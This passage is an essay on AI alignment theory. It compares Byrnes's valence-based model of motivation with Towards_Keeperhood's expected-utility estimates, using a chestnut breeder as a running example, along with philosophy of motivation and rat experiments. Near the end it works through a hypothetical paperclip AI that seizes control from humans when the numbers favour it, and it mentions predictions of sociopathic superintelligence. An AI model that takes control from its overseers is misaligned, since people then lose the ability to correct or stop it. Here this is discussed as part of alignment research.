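Byrnes expects the difference to be much greater in AI. A brain-like AGI would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one into the reward function, and he says that nobody yet knows how to do that. Without it, he expects a powerful agent to have preferences about the future and to act mainly to satisfy them. He titled a February 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He makes an exception for language models, which show some approval-seeking behaviour because they learn from human writing, but he takes no position on whether this would last as they became more powerful. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, he looks to human social drives for ideas about giving AGI good motives, but says that nobody has yet worked out what code would do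 this.

Byrnes therefore doesn't think that every agent must get through a long project the way the medical student does. An AGI without Approval Reward would still run the scoring cycle, but the scores wouldn't come from social approval, so thoughts about the future would have to motivate it in some other way.

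## The case for expected-utility estimates made by the world model

In the 2025 thread, Towards_Keeperhood suggested one such way. An agent could use its beliefs to estimate how much each piece of work raises the chance of reaching a distant goal, then decide what to do next based on those estimates. He had in mind an agent attempting something very difficult and new to it, whose value function has had no chance to learn which intermediate steps are promising.

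### A goal too far away to think about

Towards_Keeperhood said he did his work mainly because he wanted galaxies full of happy people living interesting lives, but that he didn't usually imagine those people while working, even partially. Some nearer outcomes also had valence, but a long chain of subgoals lay between his current task and those galaxies, and he doubted that anyone keeps such a chain in mind.

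This is a problem for the candy mechanism, because candy adds to a plan's score only while it is part of the thought. Someone picking a lock can easily think of the lock and the candy together, but the breeder can't think of the forest and her leaf-sample labels together. The labels let a laboratory match DNA to trees, which might reveal a genetic marker for resistance, which would let her discard weak seedlings early, which would shorten each round of breeding, and so on. By the time her thoughts reach the forest, she is no longer thinking about labels. Towards_Keeperhood didn't count getting the candy as long-term planning, since it is fairly easy and takes few steps.

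Byrnes's hierarchical concepts solve part of the problem, since "I'm running the breeding programme" fits into one thought. But labelling leaves and pollinating flowers are both part of the programme, so the concept is equally active whichever the breeder does and can't determine which she should do first.

### Storing a number with each subgoal

Towards_Keeperhood's remedy relies on *instrumental value*, the worth a subgoal has only because it makes a further goal more likely. The agent stores a guess at this worth with each subgoal. The world model produces these guesses by looking up the value function's output for the end goal and working backward. It estimates how likely the agent is to reach the larger goal, with the resources it has, after achieving the smaller one. While the breeder labels leaves, she then needs to keep in mind only that the search for a marker is worth a certain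 amount, and doesn't need to think about the forest.

As a made-up example, suppose the restored forest is worth 1,000 on some scale. Subgoal A, finding the genetic marker, has a 0.3 chance of success, and success would raise the probability of restoring the forest by 0.02. Subgoal B, growing another season of crosses, has a 0.9 chance of success, but success would raise that probability by only 0.005.

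A: 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 6

B: 0.9 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.5

On these estimates she should choose A, even though it will probably fail and B may be much more pleasant to think about. Byrnes's weighted sum could easily give the opposite answer. Suppose the forest again has a weight of +100 and its activation matches the probabilities exactly. The forest then adds 0.6 to the thought of A and 0.45 to the thought of B, and even a mild liking for outdoor work would outweigh the difference.

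The same method extends to earlier steps, one at a time. Finding the marker would be worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If a month spent learning statistics would raise her chance of finding it from 0.3 to 0.35, the month is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1. She can calculate this without thinking about the forest, because its value is already included in the 20.

The resources each job requires also matter. In a separate comment about willpower, Towards_Keeperhood (Simon Skade, according to the user page) wrote that the obvious design for a mind would have it focus wherever it can gain the most expected utility for the resources required. If the marker search takes three months and the crosses take one, the search brings 2 per month and the crosses bring 4.5, so the breeder should start with the crosses. Comparing 6 with 4.5 is right only if both jobs use the same resources.

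*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which presents a computational model of how the brain handles goals, offers some independent support for working backward from a goal. It argues that reasoning back from an active goal to an action is more tractable than projecting every possible action forward to its outcomes. It also proposes that people select a goal in one phase and pursue it in another, and that the effective value function differs substantially between the two, which resembles the distinction between choosing a plan and keeping at it. However, the proposal is a hypothesis about the brain, and an agent can reason backward from a goal without storing an expected utility for each step.

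Small errors in the stored numbers can also lead to the wrong choice. B is the better choice if the marker search has less than a 0.225 chance of success, and the breeder has no good way to tell 0.3 from 0.2. The figure of 0.02 is even harder to check, since she will restore the forest once at most. An error in that figure also affects the values she derives from it for smaller tasks.

### Why the world model might judge better

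Towards_Keeperhood initially argued that a simple value function would be bad at telling which abstract plans will work, because the agent hasn't tried many similar plans. The world model's predictions generalise further. For example, the breeder has never looked for a genetic marker, but she knows enough genetics to roughly estimate her chances.

After Byrnes answered with the candy example, Towards_Keeperhood agreed that the value function doesn't have to estimate whether a plan will work and called parts of his own version confused. He then turned to long chains of subgoals, where the thought no longer includes the outcome the value function rates highly.

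Formal work supports the claim that long-range success depends on good prediction. *General agents need world models* shows that a model of the environment can be extracted from a capable agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The more complex the goals the agent can achieve, the more accurate this model must be. This is evidence that the world model matters, but not that agents choose by expected utility, because Byrnes's agent also has a world model and would need a better one for harder goals.

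Towards_Keeperhood also expected that the value function would be too slow to learn which strategies work, even if designers rewarded the agent each time it moved closer to a difficult goal. The breeder might get a dozen such rewards in her career, which is very little data for learning to choose between research methods.

He also thinks that a learned value function can change when someone imagines a risk or a gain, but changes little in response to an abstract argument, such as the argument that an estimate should account for how similar projects usually turn out. An explicit estimate can change as soon as the agent accepts the argument. If the breeder reads that only one marker search in five succeeds, the estimate for A falls from 6 to 4 and she should switch to B, even though she may feel just as hopeful about the search as before.

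Finally, the thought of saving a thousand lives doesn't have a thousand times the valence of the thought of saving one, so felt value isn't coherent across scale. Towards_Keeperhood says he tries to correct for this in his own decisions with something more like explicit expected-utility calculation. He also finds it more natural for a very intelligent mind to consider what an action would change in the world than whether an imagined scene is appealing.

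The argument is plausible for the breeder's choice of method, where experience is scarce and published success rates are available. But the evidence that people choose this way is one person's description of himself, and someone who admires careful calculation might overestimate how much of it he does. Towards_Keeperhood accepts that agents can get long-term results without explicit estimates, and only suspects that the hardest problems require them. He has also described Byrnes's kind of agent as already roughly an expected-utility maximizer, though perhaps a very inefficient one.

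### What Towards_Keeperhood conceded

A stored expected-utility estimate doesn't motivate an agent by itself. In Towards_Keeperhood's original proposal, the value function gave each subgoal a valence roughly proportional to its stored expected utility, which would be enough to keep the agent working on it. He thought the value function might learn to do this because it would help the agent complete long tasks that eventually brought rewards.

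Byrnes thought this was unnecessary and unrealistic. He pointed out that the value function changes through something like temporal-difference learning, a simple rule with no foresight, so it can't adopt a practice for benefits that are years away. He also doubted that Towards_Keeperhood had described his own motives correctly. Byrnes said that unless Towards_Keeperhood had a very unusual personality, his moment-to-moment motivation to work was probably social.

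Towards_Keeperhood granted that this was probably right for humans, himself included, and that the valence for long-term work probably doesn't come from a value function that copies the world model's estimates. This is a large concession, because the problem of long chains began as a problem about motivation. If people keep working because they're proud of their work, the breeder can label leaves all afternoon without a stored utility estimate or any thought of the forest.

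He didn't think this changed his main point, which was an objection to Byrnes's description of inner alignment as getting the value function to predict reward accurately. If the world model's estimates produce the impressive long-range results, an accurate value function only partly determines where the agent ends up.

### Plan A or plan B

Towards_Keeperhood supported this by describing how he had chosen his current project. He had thought hard about how to raise the probability that people build a superintelligence aligned with human values, and came to think he needed to better understand whether alignment and *corrigibility* (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) are feasible. He therefore planned to go through existing proposals and play the "builder-breaker game", in which one side proposes a design and the other looks for ways it could fail.

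At each stage he compared plans by how much they would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe. He may have wanted to do this because his role models would approve. But their approval didn't determine which plan would lower the probability most, and he argued that answers to such questions add up to very long-range achievements.

For example, two breeders might be equally proud of their persistence, but one chooses her methods by estimating their chances of success, while the other uses whatever her old supervisor used. Approval explains equally well why each of them goes out on cold mornings. If only one of them ends up with a forest, the difference probably lies in the choice of method.

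Byrnes saw this as the candy example again, because the world model supplied the comparison and the value function made a low probability of catastrophe good. If the value function made a high probability good instead, the same comparison would favour plan B.

When two plans serve the same goal, the value function only needs to determine whether the goal is good or bad, and prediction determines the ranking. If the breeder values the forest at 2,000 instead of 1,000, A and B are worth 12 and 9, and A still comes first. If she hates chestnuts and values the forest at −1,000, the plans are worth −6 and −4.5, and B comes first because it does less harm. Towards_Keeperhood's example has the same form, because he judges all his projects by their effect on one probability.

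But a choice between different goals also depends on how much the agent values each one. Suppose the breeder could instead work on wheat, with a 0.5 chance of a result that raises the probability of a rust-proof variety by 0.01. If that variety is worth 1,000 to her, the work is worth 5 and she should stay with the marker. If it is worth 1,500, the work is worth 7.5 and she should switch from chestnuts to wheat. The predictions are the same in both cases, and only the value she places on wheat has changed. Most people have many goals, and the choice between them often affects their lives more than the choice of method.

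Towards_Keeperhood didn't fully accept Byrnes's division of labour. He doubted that his value function evaluates something as abstract as the probability of doom. He thought it more likely that all his reasoning on the subject came with high-valence thoughts such as "I am thinking like the person I want to be", and that the badness of a high probability was just one of his beliefs.

This could explain why he reasons carefully, but it leaves unclear why he would act on the result. Perhaps he wants to be someone who chooses the plan he has worked out to be better. In that case valence would support a general practice of following his estimates, and he would use those estimates to choose a plan. Rewards would still have to support the practice, as Byrnes insists, but they wouldn't have to favour any particular plan.

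### The critic in a later introduction to alignment

Towards_Keeperhood began publishing an introduction to AI alignment on 22 December 2025 with *[Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations* (2025). The series describes planning as a "thinking loop", the actor-critic cycle of proposing, predicting and scoring. The predictions can include probabilistic guesses about many kinds of effects, so the loop could include something close to an expected-utility estimate.

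Towards_Keeperhood argues that goal-directed reasoning generalises further than habits do. One example is the puzzle of cutting a hole in a sheet of paper with scissors and putting your whole body through it. Most people new to the puzzle have no habit that suggests a solution, but they can imagine different cuts and check whether each would work. Habits can also lead people to the wrong place, as when a driver on the way to the doctor gets distracted and misses the exit because the route to work is so familiar.

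The critic in this account is still primitive. Its training pushes it to predict future reward from the model's state, but it may learn simple correlates of reward even when the model could predict reward better. Towards_Keeperhood knows that heroin would cause high reward in his brain, but he has never taken it, so his critic doesn't give the plan of taking it a high value. He says that if the critic were a clever mind trying to predict reward, he would have become addicted just from learning that heroin exists.

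A person can be quite certain that heroin would be intensely rewarding and have no desire to take it. This example supports both views. It supports the claim that the world model can evaluate a new plan better than the critic can, at least if the aim is to predict reward. It also supports Byrnes's claim that an abstract belief doesn't motivate anyone until rewards have given valence to something in the thought.

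In the series, Towards_Keeperhood also writes that a system with separate parts has a clear critic component that determines the system's goals, so one can tell where the proposing part is steering from which outcomes the critic likes. This position is much closer to Byrnes's than Towards_Keeperhood's comments from the spring were, and he cites Byrnes for the view that human brains have such a critic.

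This is at most a partial change of mind. Towards_Keeperhood uses separately trained parts because they make alignment easier to analyse, and he doesn't claim that developers will build AGI that way. He also expects the critic's role to change as an AI becomes more capable. At first it evaluates which plan is preferable in the current situation. In a superintelligence, whatever the critic has become would rank whole histories of the universe. He expects this change because the AI would imagine consequences in more detail, revise what its values refer to as its picture of the world changes, and resolve inconsistencies among its preferences. The AI wouldn't have to think through entire histories, and with limited computing power it would pursue the best ones imperfectly.

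### Pollock on how to evaluate plans

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock gives a more developed account of how an agent could choose by expected value. He wants it to apply to both humans and artificial agents, so he argues mostly from what any agent could store and compute.

Pollock begins by arguing that agents need goals because they cannot assign a value to every possible state of the world and look for the best action in each. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts mattered, there would be 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. A real agent therefore has to pick out particular features of the world that it can improve and plan how to improve them. A plan that is likely to achieve such a goal probably has positive expected value, unless its drawbacks are too great.

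The value of the goal doesn't determine the value of the plan, though. Pollock imagines someone who wants vanilla ice cream, which a friend will give him only if he eats a dill pickle first. The plan would get him the ice cream, but he would enjoy it much less after the pickle. Plans also affect one another. A person who intends to visit a friend may find that she has to run an important errand, which would leave the visit too rushed to enjoy. Her best option is to run the errand and drop the visit. Pollock concludes that the agent should evaluate changes to its entire set of plans, comparing each change with leaving the set as it is.

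This is a problem for a single number stored with each subgoal. Suppose finding the marker would make the breeder's new crosses useless. The crosses then help only if the search fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so they add 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15. Doing both jobs is worth 9.15, but adding the stored values gives 10.5. Towards_Keeperhood's method can account for this only if the world model revises the stored values whenever the other plans change.

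Pollock does think that agents store values, and he proposes a way to do it compactly. The agent keeps a number for each simple feature that it likes or dislikes, and by default it adds them. It stores a separate number for a combination only when the sum would be wrong, as with ice cream after a pickle. With 150 such features, he estimates that the agent would need around 300 entries, compared with at least 2³⁰⁰ for a ranking of every combination. This closely resembles Byrnes's weighted sum, in which a toothache that is about to end likewise gets its own concept. For Pollock, numbers are also useful because the agent can multiply them by probabilities, which it couldn't do with a ranking.

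He also thinks most human desires are for things with only instrumental value, and that people can be wrong about these. A woman might expect to love foreign travel because she imagines beautiful sights and new food, but when she goes, she is bored on the planes and hates the food. She may travel for years and keep saying she likes it before she notices that she never enjoys it. A stored estimate of instrumental value could be out of date in the same way, and an agent that acted on the estimate without checking the reasons for it would keep making the same mistake.

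In Pollock's account, experience can correct the traveller because all these values rest on a feeling he calls "situation-liking", a general sense of satisfaction with how things are, which varies over time. Hunger, pain and other bodily states affect this feeling without involving beliefs. Through conditioning, beliefs come to affect it too, so a person can eventually value something as abstract as democracy. This is close to Byrnes's view that valence traces back to primary rewards. Pollock adds a correction for false beliefs, since someone who wants to discover a unified theory of physics doesn't want a machine to make him think he has.

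The value of one possible future is then the agent's situation-liking added up over time:

value of a future = ∫ L(t) dt

L(t) is how much the agent likes its situation at time t. The sum runs from when the agent changes its plans until it ceases to function, and the expected value of the change is the average of this sum over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Pollock sees no reason to discount later satisfaction apart from the chance of dying first. Not discounting solves the problem of the shrinking reward, but the breeder's death is still a problem. A forest that grows up after she dies can add to the total only through satisfaction she feels while alive, such as satisfaction at having given the trees a good chance.

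Pollock acknowledges that people rarely do such calculations with numbers. He thinks they estimate quantities more roughly, much as someone can look at three irregular shapes and draw another with about their average area. To judge a possible future, a person imagines it, asks herself how much she would like it, and treats the strength of her response as an estimate of its expected value. She then combines her responses to the ways a plan might turn out, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Pollock offers no experiments to show that people do this, and he argues for his design partly by saying that it is hard to see how else a sophisticated agent could work. If he is right, a breeder who consults her feelings about a plan may often be estimating its expected value.

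## When the two accounts compute the same thing and when they part

In Byrnes's formula, V = Σ wᵢaᵢ, a plan's valence is the sum of each concept's weight times its activation. This valence equals the plan's expected utility when each concept stands for an event and its activation equals the probability that the event will happen if the agent carries out the plan. Neither Byrnes nor Towards_Keeperhood states this equivalence, which is a reconstruction from their two ways of scoring a plan.

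### The sum they share

Let an outcome o be a complete list of which concepts come true, and let 1ᵢ(o) equal 1 if concept i is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Define the utility of an outcome as the total weight of the concepts that come true in it:

U(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ1ᵢ(o)

Because the order of addition doesn't matter, we can collect the terms of the plan's expected utility concept by concept:

EU(plan) = Σₒ P(o | plan) Σᵢ wᵢ1ᵢ(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₒ P(o | plan)1ᵢ(o) = Σᵢ wᵢP(i | plan)

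The last step works because the probabilities of all the outcomes that include concept i add up to the probability of i. If aᵢ = P(i | plan), the result is V.

Suppose the restored forest has a weight of 100 and fame a weight of 20. The breeder's plan has a 0.2 chance of bringing both, a 0.1 chance of the forest alone and a 0.1 chance of fame alone. Summing over the outcomes gives 0.2 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 36. Each concept has a total probability of 0.3, so summing over the concepts gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 36. The forest would make fame much more likely, but the sum over concepts needs only the separate probability of each.

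Reinforcement learning researchers use a sum of the same form in *successor features*. They describe each situation by a list of features and treat reward as a weighted sum of them, with weights wᵢ. The agent learns ψᵢ, the total amount of feature i to expect from now on, with later amounts discounted. The value of its situation is then Σ wᵢψᵢ. If a feature can occur only once and there is no discounting, ψᵢ is the probability that it will occur. When the weights change, the agent can rescore its options without relearning what its actions lead to, just as the breeder stopped liking cinnamon rolls but still knew the way to the bakery. But training pushes ψᵢ toward the correct expected total, whereas nothing in Byrnes's account similarly pushes a concept's activation toward its probability.

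Even where the two sums agree, the agents may use them differently. An expected-utility maximiser only compares plans, so adding 50 to the utility of every outcome would not change its choice. In Byrnes's cycle the zero point matters, because a thought with negative valence gives way to another. If every plan looks bad, including doing nothing, the maximiser takes the least bad one, while Byrnes's agent may go on thinking. Byrnes once suggested building such a threshold into an AGI, so that it would do nothing whenever an action's expected value fell below zero.

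### Where the equality breaks

Activation depends on which part of a plan someone is thinking about, but the probability of an outcome doesn't. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes contrasts the thought of going to the gym and so keeping a New Year's resolution with the thought of going to the loud, cold, smelly gym. Suppose a woman deciding whether to go gives keeping the resolution a weight of +5 and the unpleasantness a weight of −4. Both are certain if she goes, so the expected utility of going is +1. If she thinks mainly of the resolution, the activations might be 1 and 0.2, giving 5 − 0.8 = +4.2. If she thinks mainly of the smell, they might be 0.2 and 1, giving 1 − 4 = −3. She goes in the first case and stays home in the second, even though her beliefs are the same. Thinking for longer would probably bring both aspects to mind, but no step in Byrnes's cycle ensures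 that each counts in proportion to its probability.

Activation also fades with delay, as it did for the candy that was hours away. If it fades by a constant proportion each day, the valence of a plan is still an expected utility, with a utility function that gives later outcomes less weight. Other patterns of fading can make an agent reverse its decisions. Suppose the weight of an outcome t days away is divided by 1 + t, and the breeder can have either a success worth 6 or, two days later, a success worth 10. When the smaller success is ten days away, the scores are 6/11, or about 0.55, and 10/13, or about 0.77, so she plans to wait for the larger. When the smaller one is available immediately, the scores are 6 and 10/3, so she takes it. If activation had faded by a constant proportion each day, the ratio between the two scores would have stayed the same.

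The weights come from past reward and may not match the agent's stated goal. The breeder says she works only for the forest, but journals have often rewarded her with praise, so a published paper has a weight of +4 and the forest has a weight of +10. A slow method gives a 0.4 chance of the forest and a 0.1 chance of a paper, while a showy method gives 0.3 and 0.9. The slow method scores 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 and the showy one scores 3 + 3.6 = 6.6, so she chooses the showy one, even though it is worse for the forest. She is still maximising expected utility, but her utility function includes something she would deny caring about.

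A sum over separate concepts also fails when things are valuable only together. Suppose a chestnut that resists blight and survives hard winters is worth 100, and a tree with only one of these traits is worth nothing. One breeding method has a 50% chance of producing both traits and otherwise produces neither. Another always produces exactly one, and each trait is equally likely. Each trait has a probability of 0.5 under either method, so the methods get the same score whatever weights the traits have, although their expected utilities are 50 and 0.

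Byrnes can fix this as he did for the toothache, by treating "a tree with both traits" as its own concept. He would then have to explain where the weights come from, since past rewards can't have taught the breeder a separate weight for each of countless outcomes that have never occurred.

### One life or a thousand

Quantity causes a similar problem, because felt value may not grow in proportion to the amount at stake. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity* and have tested people for it. Suppose saving one life feels like 5 and saving a thousand feels like 8, and someone has to choose between saving one person for certain and a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand.

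By valence: 1 × 5 = 5 against 0.01 × 8 = 0.08

By expected lives: 1 × 1 = 1 against 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

The two methods give opposite answers, even though activation matches probability perfectly in the first line. Someone counting lives would take the gamble if its chance of success were above 0.1 percent, while someone going by these feelings would need a chance above 62.5 percent.

A decision theorist could still say that the person going by feeling maximises expected utility, because she has a utility function with the values 5 and 8 and is very cautious about risking a life she could certainly save. She runs into trouble when the choice repeats. Suppose she faces a thousand separate emergencies like this one. If she scores each by itself, she takes the sure rescue every time and saves exactly 1,000 people. If she gambled every time, she could expect ten successes and 10,000 lives saved,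 and she would have about a 99.95 percent chance of saving more than 1,000. If she scored the whole series as one plan, she would almost certainly prefer to gamble, provided that more lives feel even slightly better than fewer. Her choice therefore depends on how she groups the emergencies, whereas someone who counts lives gambles either way.

Whether her feeling is mistaken depends partly on what valence is. If valence represents how good something is, as Carruthers argues, then a score of 8 for a thousand lives may be inaccurate. If valence is a command, it can't be accurate or inaccurate, and one could object only that following it leads to results she doesn't want.

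### Demski's reading of the value function

In an earlier exchange, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to Byrnes's description of inner alignment as the problem that the value function might differ from the reward function. Demski argued that the two should differ. In a game that rewards being high up, a player near the top of a slide receives a lot of reward, but her position has little value because she will soon be at the bottom. Demski defined a correct value function as one that solves the problem the rewards and the world model set together, so that its prediction errors would average zero.

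Byrnes replied that he had been vague about what the value function scores, and that its role depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In one extreme case, the agent imagines a whole course of action with all its consequences, and the value function judges the entire imagined future. In the other, it imagines nothing and relies on the value function to say how promising the present situation is. A standard formula covers everything between:

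score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The agent computes a score by predicting n steps of reward and adding V(sₙ), the learned value of the situation sₙ where the prediction stops. With n = 0, the score is just the learned value. As n grows, the predicted rewards contribute more and V usually contributes less.

Byrnes thinks the brain sometimes pursues a goal by imagining the outcome and sometimes through value attached to the steps toward it. He might put on his shoes because he pictures himself eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips to the store, he might put them on without picturing candy, because the shoes themselves have acquired value. Demski pointed out that even when Byrnes imagines the trip, the value function can add what happens after the part he imagines, such as the slump after the candy.

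He also argued that an agent that could look all the way ahead and consult its reward function directly wouldn't need a value function, since it could add up the rewards. Byrnes answered that an agent often can't predict its own rewards well, for example when they depend on whether another person will be pleased, so it has to choose between imagined futures using its current value function. In Byrnes's account, the value function acts as a messier utility function, and the reward function updates it from outside after the agent has acted.

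The breeder's plans mostly fall between the extremes. She can't foresee decades of rewards, and she has no habit of restoring forests. But she can plan as far as finding the genetic marker and let a stored value stand for everything after that. Byrnes allows for plans that aim at a state with a high stored value and no immediate reward. At that point, his learned valence does the same job as Towards_Keeperhood's stored estimate of instrumental value. The two accounts differ over whether this value comes from calculation or from past reward.

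Demski then proposed reading Byrnes's value function as expected utility in the *Jeffrey–Bolker* sense, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their theory doesn't begin with a utility function over final outcomes. It gives a desirability to every proposition, including propositions about the agent's own actions, and requires these desirabilities to fit together:

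des(A) = Σ P(B | A) × des(A and B)

The Bs are different ways A could be true, exactly one of which must hold. Suppose A is "the search finds a marker", which would give the breeder a 0.4 chance of a forest worth 100. Then des(A) is 40. She could instead divide the possibilities by whether her funding continues. If it has a 0.5 chance of continuing, and the chance of the forest is 0.7 with funding and 0.1 without, the sum is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10, which is again 40.

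On this reading, the value of a situation is the desirability of the proposition "I end up in this situation", once learning is complete. The theory suits valence because it assigns a desirability to anything the agent can think of, without a separate list of final goals. But it also requires consistency, so someone who is certain that the gym is loud must find "I go to the gym" and "I go to the loud gym" equally desirable. In Byrnes's account, the two thoughts can have different valences, so Demski's reading fits an idealised value function better than the one Byrnes attributes to people.

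Both accounts also assume a list of concepts or outcomes to score. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that human values are located partly in this list. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha has sincerely given up the dietary laws, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal, even with the same tastes and the same facts.

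Aronowitz notes that Jeffrey's theory is immune to this, since redividing the possibilities never changes the desirability of an act, but the statistician Leonard Savage's older theory isn't. She also says that her argument depends on the limits of human computation and doesn't apply to ideal agents. For people, her argument blurs Byrnes's division between facts and wants. If the breeder always asks which cross to make next, her world model never predicts what would happen if she worked on wheat, so her value function never scores that outcome.

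### Whether "utility maximiser" says anything

If a weighted sum with enough concepts can match any utility function, what do we learn from being told that an agent maximises a utility function? Byrnes takes up this question in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, comparing arguments by two other AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah.

Yudkowsky imagines a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap her pineapple pizza for mushroom, then a cent to swap it back. After a hundred rounds she has spent two dollars and has the pizza she started with. If she cares only about which pizza she ends up with, she has wasted her money. Byrnes points out that she might instead enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case she got something she wanted for her two dollars. Shah argues more generally that if an agent can have preferences about the whole history of the universe,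 any behaviour could be the best way to satisfy them. One such preference assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it actually did, and 0 to every other history.

The classical theorems of decision theory don't settle the matter. As *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) explains, the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Anscombe and Aumann guarantee a utility function on consequences. But they don't specify what counts as a consequence, which could include an action such as a waiter's trip to the kitchen.

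Byrnes and Towards_Keeperhood argued about this in the comments on Byrnes's post *Foom & Doom 2*, which lists preferences about consequences among his main disagreements with Yudkowsky. Byrnes held that anything an agent wants can go into its utility function, so the term implies nothing about how the agent will behave or whether it will keep its goals until someone restricts what the function ranges over.

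Towards_Keeperhood accepted that the function should range over whole histories, but relied on a different restriction, that simple utility functions are more likely than complicated ones because some structure inside the AI has to implement the maximising. This would make Shah's construction very unlikely, because a function that singles out one exact course of behaviour needs a description about as long as the behaviour itself. He also stressed that his claim was about how smart AIs will think. Arguments like the one about the pizza show at most that a coherent agent behaves as if it had a utility function. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had explained well how to get from there to an agent that reasons this way.

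Even on Byrnes's approach, an assumption about simplicity is hard to avoid. Suppose we allow only preferences about the state of the world in 2100. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact position and motion of every particle in 2100 determines everything that happened earlier. A preference about those particles could therefore encode any behaviour between now and then. We would dismiss such a preference because it is absurdly complicated, which is also why Towards_Keeperhood dismisses Shah's construction.

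An agent's choices still depend on what the function ranges over. Byrnes sketches a hypothetical AI that judges plans by how well they fit two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second can't be a ranking of final states, because the AI could take control now and hand it back later. Suppose seizing control for a decade yields paperclips worth 10, leaving people in charge yields paperclips worth 6, and people are in control at the end in both cases. An AI that cares only about the final state seizes control. If the AI also assigns a value of 8 to people remaining in control throughout, it leaves them in charge, because that plan scores 14 and seizing control scores 10.

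An explicit expected-utility maximiser with preferences about histories would make the same choice, so the example doesn't favour valence. But it shows why Towards_Keeperhood wanted the trade-off written down. If seizing control yielded paperclips worth 20, the AI would seize it after all. He complained that without a definite function, people can imagine a different trade-off in each case and convince themselves that a proposal is safe. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written such a function.

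Part of this disagreement is verbal. Byrnes told Towards_Keeperhood that he already agreed with most of the latter's comment, but would write "desires" in most places where it said "utility function". If activation matches probability and the weights match the stated goal, no choice between plans could show which vocabulary is right. The breeder's preference for papers also fits both accounts, since it shows only that her utility function isn't the one she professes.

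Other differences would show in what an agent does. We could test whether its choices change when we describe the same plan in two ways without changing what it expects to happen, postpone two rewards by the same amount, or offer it a thousand rescues one at a time and then as a single policy. In the pizza customer's position, an agent with a simple utility function about pizza would stop paying. Choosing by a weighted sum can't produce her loop either if the activations stay fixed, because one pizza can't score both higher and lower than the other. But she could go round in circles if whichever pizza is still in the kitchen always seems more vivid to her than the one on the table.

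Towards_Keeperhood is therefore right that valence makes it harder to predict what an agent will do, since an observer has to know what the agent is attending to as well as what it believes and wants. This is a reason to want AI systems to use explicit estimates, but not evidence that they will. He expects that even an AI that thinks in utility-maximising ways may at first be too messy for anyone to easily tell what it values.

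## Whether a judgement can move anyone without valence

Suppose the breeder's estimates favour gene insertion and she believes them. Byrnes thinks she won't act on them without valence, and Towards_Keeperhood largely agrees about humans. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether a belief about what is best can by itself move anyone to act. Experiments on rats and studies of people with brain damage help answer parts of this question.

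### Hume, Smith and Nagel

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never produces an action. A traveller can use reason to work out which road leads to the sea, but this affects where he walks only if he cares about reaching the sea or avoiding it. Hume called reason the slave of the passions. He thought passions could be calm as well as violent, and that people mistake the calm ones for reason because they hardly feel them. So even if the breeder felt nothing while she compared the two methods, that doesn't show that reason alone moved her.

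Michael Smith gave this view a modern defence in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He distinguishes beliefs from desires by what happens when they don't match the world. If the breeder believes her trees are healthy and then sees cankers on them, the belief tends to disappear. If she wants the trees to be healthy, the desire tends to remain and disposes her to do something about the cankers. Smith argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and that having a goal means having a desire in this sense. Every explanation of why someone acted therefore includes a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

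Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), agreed that a desire accompanies every intentional action but denied that the desire always explains it. Some desires, like hunger, come over people, while others result from deliberation. Suppose a woman of thirty sees that she will need money at seventy and starts to save. She recognises that she will have a reason to want the money later, and this gives her a reason to save now, even without a present craving for a comfortable old age. We can then say that she wants to save, but the desire follows from her recognition of the reason. Nagel thought that someone who could never be moved in this way would fail to see the present as just one time among others in her life.

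Byrnes's near-tautology, that people do what has positive valence, is compatible with Nagel's view, because the saver does want to save by the time she acts. But Byrnes traces her motivation to past primary rewards, while Nagel would allow the recognition of a reason to produce it. Researchers could investigate this by changing what an outcome is worth to an animal, without letting the animal experience the outcome again, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

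### Rats that have to taste first

In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which brought sugar solution and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and let them press and pull without delivering anything, so the rats couldn't learn from the results. Although sugar solution is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, the rats favoured the action that had brought it only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, because the animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in each bodily state.

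Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, studied what happens when thirst goes away. For six days they alternated 32 rats between thirst and free access to water. Half the rats tasted a flavoured solution on thirsty days, and the other half tasted it on days with free access to water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, half of each group drank as much water as they liked. The experimenters then counted how often the rats pressed the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

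| State when the rats first tasted the solution | State at the test | Presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the first group differed reliably from the others. Rats that had tasted the solution only when thirsty kept working for a drink they no longer needed. In another experiment, with 36 rats, the lever brought one solution and the chain another. Once these rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action whose solution they had previously tasted when not thirsty, so they must have known which action produced which drink.

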